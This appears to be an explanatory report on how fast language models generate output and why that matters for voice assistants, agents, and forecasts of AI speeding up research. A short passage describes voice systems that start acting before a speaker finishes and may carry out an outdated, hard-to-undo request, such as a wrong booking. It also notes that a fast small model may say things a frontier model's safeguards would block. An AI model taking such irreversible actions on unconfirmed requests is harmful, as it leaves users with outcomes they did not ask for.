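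When nothing filled the silence, participants found the 6.5-second characters less engaging and less competent than the 1.5-second ones, and were less willing to talk to them again. Between the 1.5-second and 4-second characters, only ratings of response speed differed significantly. Maslych and colleagues conclude that delays above 4 seconds harm the experience. But the study tested only delays of 1.5, 4 and 6.5 seconds, so it can't locate a threshold precisely or show whether users would benefit from faster replies than 1.5 seconds.

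Fast replies don't make up for poor answers. In a study with 18 participants, Srinivas and colleagues compared small models, frontier models and a combination of the two. The small models replied much sooner in plain conversation, but participants' satisfaction averaged 2.0 out of 5 with the small models and 3.8 with the frontier models.

### Replying quickly while thinking

A voice system that reasons before responding can easily exceed these delays, even at a modest effort setting. With more thinking, GPT-Realtime-2.1 Mini's reasoning score rose from 62.7% to 74.7%, but its time to first audio grew from 0.85 to 4.28 seconds. Developers have tried several ways to avoid this trade-off between reasoning and delay.

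The simplest way to handle a delay is to fill the silence. In a study by Maslych and colleagues, characters sometimes said "Hmm, let's see..." and touched their chin while the user waited. This made 4- and 6.5-second delays seem shorter, but it didn't significantly improve engagement, perceived competence or willingness to talk again. A loading icon with a sound had no significant effect on any rating. Even so, 35 of the 54 participants ranked the spoken fillers first for future systems.

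A filler that lasts too long can also delay the answer. *Shaping Opinion* calculates the remaining silence as the system's delay minus the length of the filler, or zero if the filler is longer. Its "thinking" sound lasts 1.55 seconds, which covers the average delay of 1.04 seconds. But if the system plays the sound to the end, the answer starts about half a second later than it could have.

A more capable approach pairs a fast model with a slow one. In Srinivas and colleagues' system, a small model on a laptop talks to the user while a frontier model works in the background. The frontier model sends short statements of fact as it finds them, and the small model turns them into conversation. If the small model finishes speaking before a new statement arrives, it generates filler that fits the context.

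| Task | First sentence from the small model | First statement from the frontier model |
|---|---|---|
| Plain conversation | 0.54 s | 2.95 s |
| Questions about a database | 0.98 s | 4.85 s |
| Questions about an email inbox | 0.48 s | 7.24 s |

On two sets of factual questions, the small model's accuracy came within 6.3 percentage points of the frontier model feeding it. Participants rated the combination's speed at 4.2 out of 5, compared with 3.5 for frontier models alone. They were equally satisfied with both, but found the combination less natural-sounding. For database questions, 12 of the 18 participants ranked the combination first. The preference was weaker for the email task, where the waits were longest and the system used the most fillers, so fillers may work best for waits of moderate length.

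The small model starts talking before the frontier model has processed the request, so it may say something that the frontier model's safeguards would have prevented. It could also guess at an answer that the frontier model then contradicts. Srinivas and colleagues cite evidence that repeated corrections reduce users' trust, and they trained their small model to avoid guessing.

OpenAI sells a similar arrangement. According to its *Introducing GPT-Live*, the voice model passes hard questions to a frontier model and can keep talking until the result arrives.

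Systems can also start work while the user is still speaking, as people do. In a test of interruptions, *HiThink Turn* let its system act as soon as it recognised that the user wanted to interrupt, without waiting for a complete request. The average decision time fell from 3.38 to 1.32 seconds, and the success rate rose from 89% to 98%.

Processing a request before the speaker finishes is riskier when people change their minds. *Full-Duplex-Bench-v3* (2026) tested six systems on requests in unscripted speech. All six had trouble when speakers corrected themselves mid-sentence, and the systems that started processing early often acted on the outdated request. Someone who asks for a table on Friday, then changes it to Saturday, could still get a Friday booking. Preparing an answer early does little harm if the system can discard it, but a booking or a sent message may be hard to undo.

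### Why faster output helps only with hidden work

A person speaking at 150 words per minute produces about 3.3 tokens per second. A model that writes 50 tokens per second is 15 times as fast. It finishes the text of a 20-second spoken answer in 1.3 seconds, but the listener still hears it at the pace of speech. Increasing the model's speed from 50 to 300 tokens per second shortens the wait for a 15-token first sentence by only a quarter of a second.

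The gain from faster output is much larger for text that the user doesn't hear, such as hidden thinking. In a voice system, hidden thinking could make up most of a response as long as GPT-6.1 Sol's low-effort answers on *CaveBench*. Generating such a response would take 0.7 seconds at 750 tokens per second, compared with 10 seconds at 50 tokens per second. A voice model with fast output could therefore think briefly within a pause that most users would accept.

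Faster output also shortens the wait when the model has to write several tool requests before it can answer. Writing four 100-token requests takes 8 seconds at 50 tokens per second and 1.3 seconds at 300. Faster output doesn't shorten the time a database or email server takes to respond.

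## Why speed matters to agents apart from price

An agent runs a language model in a loop. The model chooses a step, a tool such as a search engine or a test program carries it out, and the result goes back to the model. Faster tokens let each agent finish sooner. A customer could instead use cheaper tokens to run more agents for the same money, but that often doesn't speed up a task because many steps need the result of an earlier one.

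### A bug fix as a chain of steps

Suppose an agent has to fix a bug in an online shop. Running the tests takes 5 minutes, and the agent spends the rest of its time generating tokens.

| Step | Needs the result of | Time |
|---|---|---|
| 1. Read the bug report and find the relevant code | – | 3 min |
| 2. Write a test that reproduces the bug | 1 | 2 min |
| 3. Find the cause | 2 | 4 min |
| 4. Fix the bug | 3 | 4 min |
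| 5. Look for the same mistake elsewhere | 3 | 3 min |
| 6. Update the documentation | 3 | 3 min |
| 7. Run all the tests | 4 and 5 | 5 min |
| 8. Check the results and write a summary | 6 and 7 | 2 min |

One agent working alone needs 26 minutes. Two more agents could do steps 5 and 6 while the first fixes the bug, which would cut the time to 20 minutes. Adding more agents would not reduce it further, because the longest chain of dependent steps (1, 2, 3, 4, 7 and 8) takes 20 minutes. A single agent with 14 times the output speed could do all the steps in 6.5 minutes.

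When agents are cheap, running several at once saves time on problems that would otherwise take trial and error. If a bug has three plausible causes, three agents can each investigate one, while a lone agent might have to try all three in turn. But each investigation still takes as long as it would with one agent.

### Amdahl's law

Faster output shortens only the part of a task that the model spends generating tokens. Amdahl's law, a standard formula in computing, gives the overall gain:

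overall speedup = 1 ÷ (1 − f + f ÷ s)

Here f is the share of the original time spent generating tokens, and s is the factor by which output speed increases. OpenAI advertises a maximum s of 14 for GPT-5.6 Sol. At that speed, if f is 0.5, a one-hour task takes about 32 minutes, because the 30 minutes of generation shrink to about 2 and the other 30 stay the same. The speedup is 1.9. If f is 0.9, 54 minutes of generation shrink to about 4 and the other 6 stay the same, so the task takes about 10 minutes, a speedup of 6.1.

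| Share of time generating tokens | 2.5 times the output speed | 14 times | No limit |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.1 | 1.06× | 1.10× | 1.11× |
| 0.5 | 1.4× | 1.9× | 2× |
| 0.9 | 2.2× | 6.1× | 10× |

Each further increase in output speed helps less, because generation takes up a smaller share of the task's time. If generation initially takes 90% of the time, its share falls to 39% after a 14-fold increase in speed. Doubling the speed from there would make the whole task 24% faster.

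### How agents spend their time

The share of time an agent spends on the model varies greatly with the work. In *Agentic AI Workload Characterization*, Yuan, Nayak and colleagues (2026) found some of the highest shares when they ran the Claude Code agent with two open models of about 30 billion parameters on their own GPUs. Across five sets of tasks, the model took 71–98% of the time, and decode took more than 90% of that. However, in their load tests each request received only about 30 tokens per second before the GPUs ran short of memory. With a faster model, tools would have taken a larger share of the time.

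Some agents spend most of their time waiting for other programs rather than for the model. Chang, Zhou and colleagues (2026), in *From LLM Inference to Agentic Workloads*, measured ten applications and found that in five of them, tools and other software took the largest part of the time or shared it. In an agent that operated a desktop computer, the desktop itself took over 70% of the time. In one that did automated machine-learning research, running experiments took 90%.

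The share of an agent's time spent running tools varies by task. *Not All AI Agents Are Equal* (2026) attributes 39% of the time on three coding benchmarks to commands running on the local machine, compared with 62% for answering questions by searching a local document collection. *SPORK* (2026) reports that tools took 16% of the time on customer-service-style tasks with simulated database delays and 37% on difficult web research. In the web research, half of the tool calls finished within 1.2 seconds, but the slowest 5% took at least 70 seconds.

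Some studies also count the time it takes to start the agent and the isolated environment it works in. In *AgentCgroup* (2026), this startup took 31–48% of the total time on coding tasks, and the model took 40–45%. Running tests took most of the shell command time with Claude Haiku and nearly half with another model, GLM.

The last column below gives the largest possible speedup if the model's own work took no time at all.

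| Source | Work | Time outside the model | Largest possible speedup |
|---|---|---|---|
| Yuan and colleagues | Five sets of agent tasks | 2–29% | 3.4× to 50× |
| *SPORK* | Databases and web research | 16–37% | 2.7× to 6.3× |
| *Not All AI Agents Are Equal* | Coding | about 39% | 2.6× |
| *AgentCgroup* | Coding, including start-up | 55–60% | 1.7× to 1.8× |
| Chang and colleagues | Operating a desktop | over 70% | under 1.4× |
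| Chang and colleagues | Automated research | 90% | 1.1× |

These results come from test tasks, but Zhu and colleagues collected records of real coding work. In those records, the model took 41% of the total response time and tools took about 60%, with a slight overlap. The 4% of tool calls that lasted longer than a minute accounted for 85% of the tool time, so these totals don't reflect a typical request. The median request took 38 seconds, and the median time per request was 29 seconds for the model and 0.3 seconds for tools. A faster model would therefore speed up most requests noticeably, even though tools took most of the total time.

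Model time also includes the wait for the first token. For Codex, the median wait was an estimated 3.1 seconds per step, and generating the median output of 184 tokens took about 3 seconds more. If output were 14 times faster but the initial wait stayed the same, such a step would take 3.3 seconds instead of 6.1, making it less than twice as fast.

Across all sessions, the time between an agent's last action and the user's next message made up 92% of the total. The median session was a single request with no such wait, but the total was high because people left some sessions open for hours or days. When Zhu and colleagues counted at most an hour of each pause, waiting for people still took 64% of the time, while tools took 21% and the model took 14.5%. With those shares, a model 14 times as fast would make the sessions as a whole only about 16% faster unless people also responded sooner.

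### Delays around the model

OpenAI encountered Amdahl's law when it prepared GPT-5.3-Codex-Spark, a fast coding model that runs on Cerebras chips. *Speeding up agentic workflows with WebSockets in the Responses API* (Yu and Nathan, 2026) reports that earlier flagship models generated about 65 tokens per second and that the new model was meant to exceed 1,000. The median step in Zhu and colleagues' records is 214 tokens, which takes 3.3 seconds to generate at 65 tokens per second, so one second of overhead adds 30%. At 1,000 tokens per second, the same step takes 0.2 seconds to generate, and the overhead lasts nearly five times as long as generation.

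Much of OpenAI's overhead came from treating every step as a new request. Its servers checked and processed the whole conversation again, even when only a few lines had changed. The company first removed some network trips and sped up its safety checks, which improved time to first token by close to 45%. It then kept a connection open between steps, so its servers could keep the conversation in memory and run some safety checks on only the new text.

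Yu and Nathan say these changes made agent loops 40% faster, although the early customers they cite reported gains of "up to" 40%. InfoQ reports about 15% for simple tasks and 39% for complex ones with many tool calls. The saving grows with the number of steps because the overhead recurs at each one.

Tool calls also have overhead. In Zhu and colleagues' records of Codex, nearly a fifth of the time between requesting a tool and receiving its result was not spent running the tool. They suspect that some of it was spent waiting for permission to run a command, a delay that faster chips would not reduce.

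### Cerebras's result on GDPval

Cerebras's 5.6-fold speedup on the professional tasks in GDPval compares GPT-5.6 Sol on Ultrafast with the same model on OpenAI's standard service. According to Cerebras (2026), both versions had the same weights, numerical precision and context settings, and Er adds that both ran in Codex at medium effort. Amdahl's law can therefore give a rough estimate of f:

f = (1 − 1 ÷ 5.6) ÷ (1 − 1 ÷ s)

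Cerebras doesn't give the output speeds for this test, so s is unknown. If s was 14, the advertised maximum, f would be 0.88. If s was 8, f would be 0.94. f must be at least 0.82, the value it would have if output were instantaneous. These estimates assume that both versions took the same steps and wrote the same number of tokens. If Ultrafast also shortened the wait for the first token, f includes part of that wait.

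A share this high is plausible for tasks that are mostly writing legal, financial and engineering documents. It wouldn't apply to a coding agent that spends half its time running tests. Cerebras also calls the tasks a "quality-matched sample" but doesn't explain how it selected them. If it kept only tasks that both versions did well, the result would exclude runs in which one version went wrong and wasted time.

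Cerebras also reports a 6.9-fold gain on matched questions from Humanity's Last Exam, a test of expert knowledge, but doesn't clearly state the baseline. Its earlier test on the same benchmark compared Sol with Claude Fable 5 and found a similar ratio, so this figure can't be used to estimate f.

### Shorter runs through fewer tokens

An agent can also finish sooner by using fewer tokens. GitLab compared GPT-6 Astra with GPT-5.6 Sol on its own coding benchmark and reports that a typical Astra run took 43.4% less time and used 42.7% fewer tokens. If time were proportional to tokens, the drop in tokens would explain nearly all of the time saved, without any increase in output speed. The 95th-percentile run time fell even more, by 49.2%.

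But Astra solved only 63.3% of the tasks, compared with 76.7% for Sol, so this isn't a speedup at equal capability. GitLab emphasises that Astra completed every task, but "completed" means only that each run ended with a proposed change. GitLab suggests Sol for changes that have to be right the first time.

GitLab doesn't state how many tasks it used. The two success rates would fit 19 and 23 solved out of 30, and in a test that small the difference could be due to chance. If the figures are accurate, Astra needs about 31% less running time per solved task. That helps only if someone can spot the failures quickly, and checking a wrong change can easily take longer than the time saved by the faster run.

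OpenAI says it trained GPT-5.6 for both success and efficiency, so that it would complete tasks more directly. More thinking at each step can also reduce the number of steps. In Yuan and colleagues' data-analysis tasks, Gemma averaged 18 turns with thinking and 109 without. Without thinking, it often got stuck repeating failed edits, and one run lasted 786 turns.

### Outages, markets and other deadlines

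Speed matters most when an answer loses its value over time. OpenAI suggests using Ultrafast to diagnose system failures, follow financial markets, spot suspicious transactions and help shoppers before they leave. It says its own engineers use Ultrafast during outages to read logs, trace faults, choose the next checks and help prepare a fix, though people remain responsible for deploying the fix. OpenAI gives no figures for how much sooner its systems recovered.

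A deadline limits the number of steps an agent can take. Suppose each step writes 214 tokens, waits 3.1 seconds for the first token and spends 0.1 seconds on tools, all typical values from Zhu and colleagues' records. In ten minutes, the agent can take about 84 steps at 54 tokens per second and about 172 at 750. If the wait for the first token also fell to one second, it could take more than 430, so both generation speed and the wait for the first token matter to an operator facing an outage.

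More steps don't guarantee a solution, and there is little direct evidence on how speed affects the success rate of long-running agents under a deadline. The closest evidence is a study by Barazandeh and colleagues, in which a faster tier improved simple decisions mainly when the deadline was a few seconds. An outage investigation has many more steps, so a speedup could matter even with a longer deadline, but slow log searches or restarts would reduce the gain.

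In markets, an agent's speed relative to competitors also matters. A trading firm may profit from interpreting news a few seconds before its rivals do, but the advantage shrinks once they buy the same service. An engineer repairing a website, by contrast, benefits from a faster agent even if every other company has one.

### Keeping a person's attention

GitLab argues that people stay involved when an agent finishes within a few minutes. If it takes longer, they start something else and later have to reread their request and review changes they last thought about half an hour ago. OpenAI researcher Jeffrey Wang, whom Er quotes, says that jobs on Ultrafast finish before he can switch tasks. John Crepezzi of the trading firm Jane Street, an early customer, told OpenAI that the speed makes it practical for developers to work with more focus.

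These accounts are believable, but they come from companies that sell fast models and from users those companies chose to quote. None of them measured attention. In Zhu and colleagues' records, the median pause before a user's next message was 1.4 minutes, and one pause in ten lasted more than 20 minutes. The published figures don't show whether people returned sooner after fast responses. An experiment could assign response speeds at random and measure how quickly people return and how many mistakes they catch.

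Long pauses also give cached text time to expire, so if faster agents kept people at their desks, some conversations would resume more quickly.

People probably stop noticing extra speed beyond some point. Alderson, a software developer, finds 100 to 200 tokens per second fast and says he can't skim text much faster than 100. He also expects tools and human review to limit the demand for speed. But his reading pace doesn't limit how fast an agent can usefully generate hidden thinking and tool requests.

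### Work that runs overnight

If nobody will look at the result until morning, finishing a few hours earlier may not help. Cheap tokens are then more useful than fast ones, especially for many independent tasks. Even Er, who promotes Ultrafast for Cerebras, expects customers to keep using standard speed for routine tasks that can run in parallel. Alderson says he knows of hardly anyone who uses the fast versions of OpenAI's and Anthropic's models for everyday work, because they cost too much.

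The objection is weaker when the work doesn't fit into one night. A 20-hour chain that starts at 6 p.m. ends at 2 p.m. the next day, but at twice the speed it would end at 4 a.m. A mistake in the instructions also wastes more time in a slow run, because the person may lose a whole night before discovering it.

Speed can also let people finish runs during the workday that they would otherwise leave overnight. Suppose a run takes six hours and a person needs half an hour to review it before starting the next. An eight-hour workday has time for one round. If generating output takes 90% of the original run time (f = 0.9), making output 14 times faster cuts each run to about an hour, which leaves time for five rounds. With f = 0.1, the run still takes almost five and a half hours, so there is still time for only one round.

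OpenAI expects a change of this kind in its own research. Its staff often start a batch of experiments in the evening and read the results the next morning, and the company expects Ultrafast to allow several rounds during the workday, though it has published no measurements of this. The claim is plausible if the experiments are short or consist mainly of running the language model. If OpenAI's work resembles the automated research that Chang and colleagues measured, where experiments took 90% of the time, a 14-fold increase in output speed would make each round only about 10% faster.

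## The argument that AI will think faster than humans

A system that matched a person's abilities and ran many times faster could do years of mental work in weeks. The argument that AI will reach this point has four premises:

1. Language models already write faster than people speak or read.
2. Better chips and algorithms can make them faster still.
3. A human-level system running at such speeds would do a person's mental work in much less time.
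4. This would change research, competition and people's ability to supervise AI.

Language models clearly write faster than humans at current speeds, and further gains are plausible because some chips already run a leading model at hundreds of tokens per second. It is harder to establish whether models also work faster, because a token isn't a unit of thought and much work involves waiting for something other than thinking.

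### Bostrom's speed superintelligence

The philosopher Nick Bostrom described the idea of a speed superintelligence in his 2014 book *Superintelligence*. Pablo's short reference entry, *Speed superintelligence*, summarises the definition as a system that can do what a typical human mind can do, but much faster. *Superintelligence 5*, a reading group's guide to the relevant chapter, contrasts it with a collective superintelligence, which is made up of many smaller minds, and a quality superintelligence, which can do mental work that people can't do at all.

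A group of minds has to divide a task and spend time communicating, while a single fast mind doesn't. In the guide's example, a person running at ten times normal speed would find a fact on the internet ten times sooner, but ten people searching in parallel would find it only a little sooner than one. A group has an advantage if its members bring different knowledge and approaches, though copies of one model would vary less in these ways than a group of people.

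Bostrom's case for a large speed advantage starts with hardware. According to the guide, electronic components can be ten million times faster than neurons and communicate about two million times faster. These ratios are weak evidence of thinking speed, because a model must complete a long chain of operations for each token. Groq's LPX rack, the fastest system that Artificial Analysis measured, generated text about a thousand times as fast as people speak, but with a model far smaller than the leading ones.

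### Steinhardt's forecast for 2030

*What will GPT-2030 look like?* (Steinhardt, 2023) bases a forecast on measured speeds. OpenAI's models counted up from 1 and stopped after a set number of tokens, between 100 and 1,900. Fitting a line to the times separated writing speed from the initial wait. In April 2023, GPT-4 wrote 493 tokens per minute, or 8.2 per second, and the smaller GPT-3.5 Turbo wrote 27 per second. Steinhardt put human thinking at 380 words per minute, or about 500 tokens, so GPT-4 wrote at roughly the pace of human thought.

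After more than ten hours studying trends in model size and hardware, Steinhardt was still very uncertain whether larger models or better chips would affect speed more. The median forecast was that by 2030 models would process words five times as fast as people (about 42 tokens per second), with a 50% chance of a figure between 0.5 and 20 times (about 4 to 167 tokens per second). GPT-6 Astra's 54 tokens per second is already above the median and well within that range.

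Steinhardt's measurements also change estimates of past progress, because they are much lower than the 40 tokens per second that Cameron remembered for GPT-4 in 2023. A comment on *What will GPT-2030 look like?* may explain the difference: the GPT-4 version of November 2023 ran at about 50 tokens per second soon after release and at about 20 later. Counted from April 2023, the default speed of leading models has grown about 6.5-fold, or 1.7 times per year, but most of that increase came within the first seven months. Speed at GPT-4's level of ability would also have grown faster, by about five times per year instead of 2.7.

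Steinhardt expected that operators could make models much faster by accepting lower total output. Under this rule, making a model k² times as fast divides total output by only k. With k = 5, a model that runs at five times human speed would reach 125 times human speed, and each token would cost five times as much. The number of copies would fall by a factor of k³, from 1.8 million to 14,400. Steinhardt's own example keeps 360,000 copies at the higher speed, which contradicts the rule because total output would rise.

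The rule also seems to understate how hard it is to speed up models on GPUs. It relies on splitting each layer across many chips, and Steinhardt estimated that GPT-3 could run this way on 576 A100s, at least 30 times as fast as on eight. By Epoch AI's formula, which includes the delay of every exchange between chips, GPT-3 reaches its top speed on 42 of the newer H100s. In Epoch AI's fuller model, nearly doubling DeepSeek-V3's speed raised the cost per token more than 30-fold, while Steinhardt's rule would predict an increase of about 40%.

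### The speeds assumed in *AI 2027*

*AI 2027*, a scenario published in April 2025, describes a company that uses AI systems to automate its own research. Dean (2025), in *Compute Forecast*, estimates that the company would run 300,000 copies of these systems at 230 tokens per second each in early 2027, and 600,000 copies at 430 tokens per second each by the end of the year.

Dean describes the average as about 20 times human thinking speed. Elsewhere the forecast equates 50 times human speed with 500 words per second, which implies that people think at 10 words per second, or 600 per minute. If people think at Steinhardt's figure of 380 words per minute, which is also plausible, the same models would be about 32 times as fast as a person, more than half again Dean's multiple.

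Dean calculates the speeds from memory bandwidth, assuming a chip that reads 720 terabytes per second and a model with 10 trillion parameters. If each of 1,000 chips holds one copy of the model and serves 440 streams, every stream gets 45 tokens per second. If each copy is spread over ten chips and serves ten streams, the speed rises to 1,350 tokens per second, but the number of streams falls from 440,000 to 1,000. Dean picked a point between these extremes on the assumption that the company would value speed and the number of streams about equally.

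The figure of 1,350 tokens per second excludes delays from communication between chips. Dean's model has 250 layers. If each layer required three exchanges, at the 2.4 microseconds that Shen and colleagues measured on a GB200 rack, communication would add 1.8 milliseconds per token and reduce the speed to about 390 tokens per second, unless each pass produced several tokens. This calculation suggests that communication could change the results substantially at the fastest speeds, although Dean doubts that it would change them much.

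These speeds no longer look extreme, since OpenAI already advertises a higher one for GPT-5.6 Sol. The larger assumption is that hundreds of thousands of copies could run that fast. Xie and colleagues estimated that 40 Cerebras wafers, drawing about a megawatt, could serve 256 long requests to DeepSeek-V4-Pro at once. At that rate, 300,000 copies would need about 47,000 wafers and 1.2 gigawatts, although shorter contexts would reduce both.

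### Gwern's ten milliseconds

*LLMs Can Be Faster Than You Think*, an essay by the pseudonymous writer Gwern, starts with a demonstration in which a 70-billion-parameter Llama model on Cerebras chips wrote 1,500 tokens per second and finished a programming task in 1.5 seconds. Gwern "wouldn't be surprised" if that time could fall to about 10 milliseconds, roughly how long a virtual-reality headset takes to draw a new image.

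The essay lists many ways to save time. Programmers could design a language that needs very few tokens, and developers could train a model to do in a few passes what now takes a long chain of written reasoning. Engineers could merge layers, build the weights into a chip, and run the chip at a much higher clock speed with heavy cooling. A system could also prepare for a user's likely answers while waiting for the real one.

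Gwern doesn't calculate the combined gain. If the original task spent its whole 1.5 seconds writing, it used about 2,250 tokens. Even LPX, at its measured 3,431 tokens per second, could write only 34 tokens in 10 milliseconds, so most of the improvement would have to come from using far fewer tokens or producing many at once. Several of the proposals also shrink the model, so the resulting system might be less capable. Gwern suggests running ten small, fast copies and choosing the best answer to recover the lost quality, but nobody has shown that this would work at such speeds.

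The table puts these forecasts on the same scale as 2026 speeds, using Steinhardt's 500 tokens per minute for human thought.

| Forecast or system | Tokens per second | Multiple of human thinking rate |
|---|---|---|
| Steinhardt, median for 2030 | 42 | 5 |
| Steinhardt, at five times the cost | 1,040 | 125 |
| *AI 2027*, early 2027 | 230 | 28 |
| *AI 2027*, late 2027 | 430 | 52 |
| GPT-6 Astra, measured default | 54 | 6 |
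| GPT-5.6 Sol, advertised maximum | 750 | 90 |
| Gemma 4 31B on LPX, measured | 3,431 | 412 |

### How many tokens replace a minute of thought

The multiples in the table depend heavily on which human activity is the baseline. The next table lists several rates that Steinhardt collected, converted at 4/3 tokens per word, along with Dean's figure.

| Human activity | Words per minute | Tokens per second | Model at 50 tokens/s | Model at 750 tokens/s |
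|---|---|---|---|---|
| Speaking | 160 | 3.6 | 14× | 211× |
| Reading | 300 | 6.7 | 7.5× | 113× |
| Thinking, as people experience it | 380 | 8.3 | 6× | 90× |
| Thinking, Dean's assumption | 600 | 13.3 | 3.8× | 56× |
| Thinking, expanded into full sentences | 4,200 | 93 | 0.5× | 8× |

The two rates for human thinking that Steinhardt cites, 380 and 4,200 words per minute, differ because people think in fragments, and a few words of thought can stand for a whole written sentence. Steinhardt used 380 mainly because it is close to the rates for reading and listening. If a model has to write out everything that a person leaves implicit, 4,200 is the fairer comparison. By that measure, a model at 50 tokens per second is half as fast as a person. Neither figure includes thinking without words, such as picturing how two parts fit together.

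The comparison can also understate how fast models are relative to people. Steinhardt notes that models often produce finished code or arguments with references, which take a person much longer to write than to think about.

It is more useful to ask how many tokens a model needs to do the same work. Suppose a person has 380 words of thought in a minute, or 6.3 per second, and a model needs m tokens for each of those words. Then

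speed compared with a person = output speed ÷ (6.3 × m)

| Tokens per human word (m) | Tokens for one minute of human thought | Model at 50 tokens/s | Model at 750 tokens/s |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 380 | 7.9× | 118× |
| 10 | 3,800 | 0.8× | 12× |
| 100 | 38,000 | 0.08× | 1.2× |

If m is 100, a model generating 750 tokens per second barely keeps up with a person, and a model generating 50 tokens per second takes almost 13 minutes to do the thinking a person does in one.

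Competition mathematics gives a rough idea of m for one kind of work. The AIME allows three hours for 15 problems, or 12 minutes each, which is about 4,560 words of thought at Steinhardt's rate. DeepSeek's V4.1-Flash wrote an average of 4,600 to 11,400 tokens per problem on the 2026 contest, depending on its effort setting, so m was between 1 and 2.5. At 50 tokens per second, it would take 1.5 to 3.8 minutes per problem, which is three to eight times as fast as the exam requires. At 750 tokens per second, it would be about 47 to 117 times as fast. The 12 minutes come from the exam's time limit rather than from measured solving times, and few contestants solve every problem.

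Spoken conversation gives the opposite result, since voice systems generate text far faster than anyone speaks but still take longer than people to reply.

Even for one model and one kind of question, m rises with the effort setting. When a model fails a task that a person can do, extra speed doesn't help unless another attempt succeeds. Steinhardt therefore warns against imagining a "sped-up human" and prefers to think of a fast worker with an unusual mix of skills.

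In *Takeoff Forecast*, another part of *AI 2027*, Kokotajlo and Lifland (2025) avoid part of the problem by defining speed as how quickly a model completes tasks. Their "superhuman coder" works at 30 times human speed if it finishes coding tasks in a thirtieth of the time a human takes, however fast it writes. They treat 200,000 copies writing 400 tokens per second as equivalent to 50,000 agents that work 30 times as fast as the best researchers. That is 53 tokens per second to do the work of one researcher, or about eight tokens per human word. By this standard, a model at today's default speeds works at about the pace of one person.

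The best test would time people and AI systems on the same long tasks and count only successful work. The time horizons published by METR, an organisation that tests AI systems, are based on how long skilled people need for each task and don't include how long the model takes.

### Faster workers and more workers

Economic models don't always distinguish between faster workers and additional ones. In the growth model of Jones and Tonetti, people and machines can substitute for each other within each task:

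output of a task = machine productivity × machines + worker productivity × workers

In this formula, doubling a worker's speed has the same effect as hiring a second worker. That is reasonable for packing boxes, but less so for research, where people duplicate each other's work and many steps depend on earlier results. Models of research therefore often add a penalty for working in parallel:

research effort = speed × workers^λ

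Here λ is between 0 and 1. If it is 0.5, a laboratory with 30 times as many researchers produces 5.5 times the research effort, while one whose researchers work 30 times as fast produces 30 times the effort. This is the strongest economic reason to treat speed separately from the number of researchers. The distinction also applies to AI systems, since a provider can use the same chips to run many slow copies or a few fast ones.

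But faster researchers still need to run experiments. Kokotajlo and Lifland estimate how much AI research would speed up if every researcher at a company worked 30 times as fast with the same computing power. Each would then have a thirtieth of the usual computing power per hour of their own working time. In a poll of six AI safety researchers, the median respondent expected to work at 60% of their normal pace with a tenth of the computing power. Kokotajlo and Lifland reduced this to 40%, because leading AI companies rely more on large experiments, and extrapolated to 22% for a thirtieth. Thirty times 22% gives about seven times normal progress.

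The adjustment changes the result a great deal. Extrapolating proportionally from the poll's unadjusted answer gives 47%, or 14 times normal progress. The poll had too few respondents to show which figure is closer to the truth.

Kokotajlo and Lifland expect having 30 times as many workers to speed up progress by a further factor of about three, with a range of 1.5 to 6. The extra workers could check experiments for mistakes before running them, stop failed ones early and pursue theoretical work that needs little computing power. Raising everyone to the level of the best researcher also helps, but using near-identical copies loses some variety. All these factors together give about 26 times the usual rate of software progress. In another survey they cite, five current or former employees of AI companies imagined having 30 copies of every colleague, each working 30 times as fast. Their estimates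 of overall AI progress ranged from 1.5 to 20 times the current pace and averaged about five.

In *Slow corporations as an intuition pump for AI R&D automation*, Greenblatt and Lifland imagine a company with the same total computing power as an ordinary AI laboratory but much less working time and fewer researchers. Anyone who expects this company to make far less progress should also expect a laboratory with far more time and staff to make more progress than an ordinary one. They also imagine a laboratory with 50 times the working time and workforce, staffed only by world-class researchers. Their best guess is that it would progress about 20 times as fast.

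Losing labour and adding it may not have symmetrical effects. Today's laboratories are organised around their current mix of researchers and chips, so a company that lost most of its labour would suffer from the mismatch as well as the loss. Adding labour would also create a mismatch. The comparison makes it hard to believe that faster researchers would gain nothing, but it doesn't show that the gain would be 20-fold.

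### Experiments, chips and laboratories

Astral Codex Ten's *My Takeaways From AI 2027* defends the scenario against the objection that computing power would limit progress. It accepts that this is partly true, but argues that making the same researchers think faster must still help somewhat, and that small gains can compound.

The limit is important enough to shape the scenario's budget. In late 2027, Dean's company uses 6% of its computing power to run its automated researchers and 35% for their experiments. Dean doesn't give the researchers a larger share because the company would already have plenty of labour and too little computing power for experiments.

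Later work from the same group, the AI Futures Project's *AI Futures Model* (2025), puts more weight on this. Its median date for full automation of coding is three to five years later than the earlier model's, largely because its estimate of how much AI will speed up research before then is lower. Once coding is automated, further improvements in coding matter less and less because the supply of chips limits experiments. "Research taste", the ability to choose good experiments and learn from them, matters more. Generating tokens faster improves research taste only if more thinking leads to better choices.

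*Q2.5 2026 timelines update* (2026) bases its forecasts most heavily on uplift, which is how much AI speeds up people's work. Uplift is hard to measure, but it is more relevant than output speed because it accounts for time spent on failed attempts, waiting and human review.

The same limit appears in models of the wider economy. Jones and Tonetti treat tasks as complements, so a large supply of one can't fully make up for a shortage of another. In a simple case, half the tasks speed up, no resources move between tasks, and total output is the harmonic mean of the tasks' outputs. By Amdahl's law, even an unlimited speedup of that half can then at most double total output.

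Epoch AI's *Most AI value will come from broad automation, not from R&D* questions whether faster research would matter much. It attributes about 10% of productivity growth to private research and development and about 50% to capital deepening (giving workers more equipment). Much research also needs laboratories and instruments, which faster thinking doesn't supply.

A physicist in the discussion below *Superintelligence 5* describes how graphene experiments became harder to prepare. The first ones needed little more than a flake of graphene and a few wires. Later ones required two large, clean sheets separated by a layer of another substance, with every surface smooth and the wires in exact positions. A faster mind could plan such an experiment sooner, but people or machines would still have to make the sample.

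Mathematics is the most favourable case for speed. Steinhardt expects the largest effects where a model has the right skills, can get data quickly and can check its own progress. Proving theorems meets all three conditions. Some software work also meets them, but the automated machine-learning research that Chang and colleagues measured does not, because experiments took most of the time.

### Winning by being faster

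Speed can matter more in a contest than in ordinary work, because a participant only has to be faster than the opponent. Gwern argues that a crude but fast system can beat a more intelligent one. A trading firm that is a nanosecond faster may win most of the trades. A robot hand with a high-speed camera can win every round of rock-paper-scissors by seeing which shape its opponent is forming and playing the one that beats it. AlphaStar, DeepMind's system for the strategy game StarCraft, could gain an advantage from superhuman control of individual units, so researchers tried to limit its speed.

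In these contests, unlike many others, participants can act at once, they see the results immediately, and a small lead decides the outcome. The rock-paper-scissors robot wins because it moves after seeing its opponent's hand, which isn't possible when both sides commit in advance. A trader who only has to respond first to a price doesn't need to understand the company better than other traders do. But when traders are estimating what the company will be worth in five years, a better analysis can easily outweigh a delay of several minutes.

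In Barazandeh and colleagues' experiment with deadlines, a fast model that answered without thinking did best at the shortest deadline, but it lost its advantage once a more capable model had time to finish.

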